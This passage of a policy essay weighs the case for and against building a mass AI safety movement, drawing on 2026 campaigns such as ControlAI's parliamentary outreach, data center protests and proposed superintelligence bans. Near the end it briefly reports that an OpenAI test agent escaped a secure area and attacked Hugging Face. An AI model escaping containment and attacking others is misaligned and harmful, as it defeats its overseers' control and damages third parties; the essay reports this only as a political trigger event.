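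An outright ban is also hard to defend as proportionate, because it treats a small facility like one that uses as much power as a city. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury did better by banning only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. How much residents lose from a ban depends on what the developer would have offered. A data center employs few people but can pay a lot of property tax, so a town with a generous offer loses more than one that was about to grant a large tax break. The country loses little from one town's ban, since the developer can usually build elsewhere, but the loss grows as more places refuse. Voters can repeal a ban if the evidence changes, but an outright ban gives officials no reason to reconsider if quieter cooling or a better deal on electricity becomes available.

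A rule that made developers pay for their own grid connections and meet a noise limit would address most of the residents' complaints and still let some projects go ahead. Husted's bill would have imposed the first requirement. Brown, who beat Husted, had called him "the face of data centers", so the bill may have failed more because Husted had little time and credibility left than because of the idea's merits.

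## The argument over building an AI safety movement

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, but safety advocates disagree about whether to organise them. Supporters think a movement could turn public worry into laws. Opponents expect it to produce bad laws or to make AI safety one party's cause. Both sides reason mostly from experience, so their claims need checking against earlier movements and the events of 2026.

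### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, made the fullest case against a movement in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, where he predicted four problems. He supports some safety rules, so this is a dispute among people who want AI regulated.

One problem for an AI safety movement is that useful policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed to stop development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. A few experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but volunteers who joined to win it may see the change as betrayal. It is also hard to show volunteers progress, because nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths.

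Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large crowds to a protest, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those causes have more supporters and simpler demands.

The movement might also look manufactured. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly when the activists seem to speak for millions of other voters. If safety donors pay to create the movement, opponents can dismiss all public support as bought, including support that existed before. Some activists will also say or do extreme things, and experts funded by the same donors will get part of the blame.

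Leicht would rather have narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright or unions on automation. Leicht's model for this is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

### How the predictions fared in 2026

Campaigns seem able to change their demands, at least to stronger ones. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, first asked British lawmakers to recognise the danger and support binding rules. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how staff then began arguing for a ban, and lawmakers kept signing up. But those who signed the original statement haven't necessarily endorsed a ban. Leicht cited Brexit as a movement that couldn't transfer to another goal, yet many Leave voters later followed Nigel Farage to Reform UK over immigration. Campaigners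 can probably raise a demand more easily than they can replace it with a technical one, such as a new way to decide which models a law covers.

Leicht was largely right about which concerns would draw crowds. *AI populism's warning shots*, from April 2026, argues that most people who protest about AI will care mainly about how it affects causes they already supported. By August, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Leicht, reported that public attention to AI had grown greatly in six months and that data center protests were spreading. But safety groups didn't start most of those protests, so the protests aren't a case of outsiders capturing a movement that safety groups had built.

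The AI safety movement has also had some influence on environmental groups. *Congress*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch supporting Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, opens with the risk of extinction rather than with water or power.

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, predicted that any pause that could pass Congress would lose the parts that matter most for safety, perhaps including limits on chip exports. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, pointed out that the bill bans exports of advanced chips to countries without similar safeguards. That doesn't refute the prediction, because Leicht knew about the export limits and was predicting what would survive negotiations over the final law.

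Opponents have accused the movement of being manufactured. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed public warnings about AI as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". There is little sign that the accusation worked. Politicians in both parties still responded to anger over data centers, probably because the residents at town meetings were obviously real. The 99–1 Senate vote, Leicht's main example of the power of spontaneous opposition, is weak evidence because the ban on state laws had failed before the vote.

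It is too early to say whether radicals have damaged the experts' credibility. Worry about AI stayed high after the attack on Altman's home, but nobody seems to have measured whether lawmakers trust safety researchers less. Some organisations clearly fear such damage. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, parted with John Sherman about two weeks after making him its director of public engagement, when clips emerged of him saying that the public should burn down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

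Leicht also argued that radicals could not help moderates on this issue, because no moderates wanted a milder version of a pause. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data center bill within hours. By November Leicht's argument looked weaker, because Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a milder version of a pause, but there is no evidence that protesters prompted the proposal.

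### The case for organising the public

Supporters of a movement begin by arguing that insider advocacy has achieved little. Transformer lists its successes as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU is weakening its law. In 2024 safety advocates backed a fairly moderate California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits. AI companies fought it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker bill, Senate Bill 53, without a mass movement forcing him to. Insider advocacy has therefore achieved something in America, though progress has been slow and the rules are weak.

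Social Change Lab published a report in 2025 that called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Its researchers think social movements are well suited to AI because the technology changes quickly and does several kinds of harm. Cathy Rogers, a co-author, told Transformer that climate groups could use very different tactics because they shared the goal of limiting warming. She wasn't sure AI's critics could agree on a goal. This is a serious gap in the case for a movement, because striking screenwriters and residents fighting a data center could both win without making superintelligence any safer.

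Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, makes a better argument. He says Congress will act on AI one way or another, and whoever is organised will shape the law. His argument became harder to answer as the year went on. In April, Leicht suggested in *Seductive Salience* that both sides use their political money to keep technical questions out of campaigns, so that experts could settle them quietly. Instead, the two sides spent more than $70 million on the elections. The fight is already public, and safety advocates won't make it quieter by staying out of it.

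Leicht admits to being troubled that this plan would delay the public's say, but thinks elected representatives deserve a first attempt, which voters can then judge. However, companies have much better access to those representatives during the quiet period. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Some of those meetings were surely routine, but the imbalance is large.

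Public pressure can correct it only if people act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions in which average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The essay argues that money prevails on issues that get little public attention, but votes prevail once an issue becomes prominent. Candidates' sudden interest in data centers fits that argument.

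Fear of extinction doesn't seem to make many people act. The same essay reports a randomised trial from March 2026, in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The score of 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, though the strongest themes were jobs and children.

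Talking about jobs may not bring people out to protest either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in which people in several countries read political arguments about AI's economic effects. The arguments changed which policies people preferred but made them less likely to take political action. They also reduced support for the most extreme petitions, which is mild evidence that the politics of AI need not polarise people.

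Campaigners at least don't have to hide the risk of catastrophe to keep people concerned about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who read about catastrophe did not become less concerned about harms such as bias.

### ControlAI's direct approach to lawmakers

ControlAI went directly to lawmakers rather than working out how to mobilise the public. Starting in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, its staff emailed British lawmakers, briefed them on the risk of extinction from AI and asked them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, including 93 at Westminster. About half of the lawmakers they met who did not already support the campaign went on to sign.

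lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, calls this among the fastest and most resource-efficient British campaigns the authors found. The authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Their figures for staff and time allow a rough check:

| Campaign | Supporters | Supporters per year | Supporters per year of one lobbyist's work |
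|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 lawmakers | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 lawmakers | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI won many signatures per lobbyist, but Zero Hour may have been just as efficient. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, looks inefficient by this measure. It had the easiest request, since MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion, and it had far more staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. Yet it is the campaign in the table that won a major climate law, so signatures per lobbyist are a poor measure of success.

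ControlAI's signatures have led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in Britain and the United States to ban superintelligent AI. ControlAI drafted the British bill, but it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

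ControlAI is now trying the method elsewhere. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) credits this effort with prompting a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and the group says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries.

Both sides could cite these results in their favor. ControlAI mostly lobbies lawmakers directly, and emails from its British subscribers brought in only an estimated 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters, so its results are weak evidence for a mass movement. But its staff talk openly about extinction, which many insiders had advised against. Its results probably differ from those of Social Change Lab's trial because the audiences were different. A lawmaker who agrees to a briefing can ask questions and then sign something, while a member of the public who hears that everyone might die has no obvious next step.

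### Four routes to support in both parties

Advocates who want to avoid the fate of climate policy have proposed several ways to do it.

| Route | How it would work | Best precedent | Main risk | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause only | Groups take no position on anything except AI, so voters have no other reason to reject them | The Big Ask | The coalition stays small, or opponents split it anyway | New supporters come mostly from one party |
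| Separate messengers | Conservatives hear the case from conservatives, and liberals from liberals | The Conservative Environment Network in Britain | Each messenger drifts towards a different policy | They stop backing the same bill |
| Left–right populist alliance | Both wings act on their distrust of technology companies | The defeat of the ban on state AI laws | It can block a law but can't agree on one | Moderates in both parties attack its bills |
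| Local issues | Neighbours unite against a harm close to home | The data center votes of November 2026 | A win moves the building and leaves the danger | Groups dissolve once the developer leaves |

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety organisations should stick to one cause. An astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would look less credible if she also campaigned about zoning. The essay recommends that the organisations stay non-partisan and that their spokespeople keep their opinions on other issues to themselves. It also recommends recruiting champions on the left and the right, on the grounds that hostile companies will probably try to make the issue partisan whatever advocates do. ControlAI's supporters include John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, so recruiting from both sides can work in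 Britain, but American legislators are under more pressure to side with their party.

The Conservative Environment Network shows both the strength and the limits of separate messengers. Conservative insiders founded the network, which at its peak had more than 130 MPs, about 37% of the party's total. After the 2024 election it had only 49, but its share rose slightly, to 40%, because the party itself fell to 121 seats. More worryingly, even a group this large didn't stop the party's leader from promising to repeal the Climate Change Act.

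Different messengers may be able to use the same message. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all of them. The story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test area, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and don't show how anyone would vote, but the result is encouraging for advocates who want to mention extinction without opening with it.

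A populist alliance is good at blocking laws because its members don't have to agree on their reasons. Passing a law usually takes 60 Senate votes, and Leicht notes that earlier ideas shared by Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, such as capping credit card interest, have made no progress. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht adds that Republicans would struggle to turn against AI because they depend partly on technology donors and are in power as it spreads. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* answers that broad coalitions always need uncomfortable allies. Such coalitions do need them, but the allies still have to agree on a bill. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, may be a better test of the alliance than a pause because its aim is narrower.

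Local campaigns against data centers recruit far more people than PauseAI, whose largest protest drew about 300. More than 800 American groups are fighting data centers, and a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that such fights could lead to broader regulation, as happened after the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful posts on social media. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator wide powers over the platforms and now covers AI chatbots. This is a good precedent for child safety but a weaker one for data centers. Her father and the lawmakers were both targeting the platforms' design, whereas a town that blocks a data center has no further objection to the models the center would have run.

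### Heninger's and Harrison's advice

Heninger drew several lessons for AI safety from the history of environmentalism. The most important is to make allies in both parties, and to keep trying even after the issue starts to become partisan. The politics of GM food support this lesson, since American leaders of both parties agreed on the issue and voters never split along party lines. The main evidence against the lesson is that green groups failed to win over moderate Republicans in 2009.

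Heninger also warns against proposing flawed bills and losing, as Clinton and Gore did with the energy tax. But a defeat isn't always harmful. Washington State's voters rejected two carbon measures before legislators passed a cap on emissions, and California enacted its AI law a year after the veto. Losing seems to do the most damage when the other party can campaign on it for years.

Another piece of advice is to avoid taking on allies' unrelated causes. Advocates can probably follow it and still build a broad coalition. The European campaign against GM crops included farmers, consumer groups and churches, which joined for different reasons but asked for the same thing. PauseAI's American branch similarly welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions.

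Heninger favors local issues because they produce unusual partnerships across party lines. The data center votes show such partnerships among voters, but members of Congress have divided over data centers more than over any other AI issue. Local disputes can therefore become national and partisan within a year or two. Heninger's last recommendation is to be candid about uncertainty. ControlAI's experience only partly tests this advice, because its staff were frank about extinction but also very confident.

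In contrast, Harrison's advice to protesters in a 2023 study was to stress injustice and blame specific companies by name rather than an abstract race between them. The research on mobilisation supports this, because people respond to specific harms they can fight. But AI safety has many sympathisers inside the companies, and protesters who treat all staff as villains could lose these allies, which opponents of Monsanto never had. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI contract, and the company decided not to renew it.

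Harrison also recommended an alliance with artists, and that advice has held up well. Musicians in Nashville were one reason Blackburn opposed the ban on state AI laws. But artists may leave the alliance once they get a copyright rule, which would do little about catastrophic risk. Harrison opposed sabotage but suggested that the movement consider disrupting prominent AI events. The experiments on climate protest give only mixed support for such disruption.

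Harrison's best recommendation may be to build organisations before a trigger event occurs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who works with ControlAI, complaining that she had to scroll far down the news to find the story. Groups that had prepared could still use the incident. ControlAI already had an amendment about shutting down dangerous systems, and Engagious was testing the story on voters within days. The bills to ban superintelligence followed in September, though their sponsors may have planned them earlier.

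Harrison thought the biggest obstacle to a pause was that no politician in power supported one. That is partly out of date, since members of Congress have now introduced bills. But Sanders and Casar have far less power than the European Greens had when they sat in governments that could block an approval on their own.

### How far the comparisons carry

AI is easier to defend than GM food because people can see what it does for them. An AI company also can't switch to a harmless substitute as easily as European supermarkets replaced GM soya. In this respect AI is closer to fossil fuels, and the yellow vest protests show what can happen when a rule raises the price of something people rely on. A limit on future models would hurt people less, because they could keep the models they already use. They would still lose future benefits, such as new medicines. *Notes from the other existential risk*,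 by a climate campaigner, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer.

Military rivalry is a bigger difference. A country that halts AI development might make its enemies stronger, whereas one that refuses GM crops doesn't. On this issue, researchers more often compare AI to nuclear weapons than to reactors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison. AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, it has uses across the whole economy, and experts disagree more about its risks. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful for showing what won't work. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as a plan to preserve American dominance. A treaty that froze America's lead in AI could fail for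 the same reason. On the other hand, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, climate campaigners once dismissed China as a wrecker, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels.

No earlier industry had so many leaders warning that its own product might cause a catastrophe. ControlAI's statement to lawmakers opens by citing AI company chiefs, whereas opponents of oil and GM crops had no comparable warnings from industry leaders to cite. These warnings make the danger easier to believe but the leaders' motives harder to judge, since a company might exaggerate the danger to seem important or to shape the rules. The movement is also helped by the small number of leading companies, because a law on the most advanced AI systems might cover only a handful of firms, while climate policy has to change the behaviour of billions of people.

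The size of the possible harm matters most in deciding whether to delay AI. By the earlier calculation, a ten-year delay that caused 10,000 deaths but removed the danger would be worthwhile if the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive was above one in 800,000. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further. Europe's mistakes over GM food are therefore very weak evidence about whether to delay dangerous AI.

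That doesn't make every delay wise, because a delay could also increase the danger. Suppose an American pause lowered the chance of American companies causing such a catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the chance of a less careful foreign developer causing one by three. The pause would then add one percentage point to the risk, an average loss of 80 million lives. If the two figures were reversed, the pause would save 80 million lives on average. A backfire could do far more harm with AI than it did with crops or reactors, and judging whether a pause would help requires a guess about foreign governments that can't be drawn from studies of protest.

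### When avoiding partisanship costs honesty or speed

Some advocates think that trying to stay respectable has itself done harm. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that policy experts warned ControlAI it could not talk to politicians about extinction or binding rules, and recommended raising current issues instead. By February 2026, 112 British lawmakers had supported ControlAI's campaign. The experts were clearly wrong that the subject could not be raised, although signing a statement is much easier than voting for a costly law.

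One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that by avoiding the left, safety-minded people lost a healthy suspicion of business and went to work for companies that are now racing each other. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it a poor ally against a technology that might be too powerful. Sanders is an obvious exception. The complaint about companies seems partly fair, but people could have been suspicious of them without joining the left.

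The argument about speed is stronger. In the earlier climate example, the strong partisan law prevented 300 million tonnes of emissions in the three years before the next government repealed it, compared with 120 million for the weaker bipartisan law. The bipartisan law lasted, and over 15 years it prevented twice as much as the partisan one. But if the most dangerous AI systems will arrive within a few years, immediate protection is worth more than durability, and advocates should worry less about repeal.

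But advocates in Washington can't act on that argument yet. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a federal law needs either his signature or a lot of Republican votes. One party can pass laws alone in states such as California and New York, but Congress can preempt those laws, so their backers still need some Republican support.
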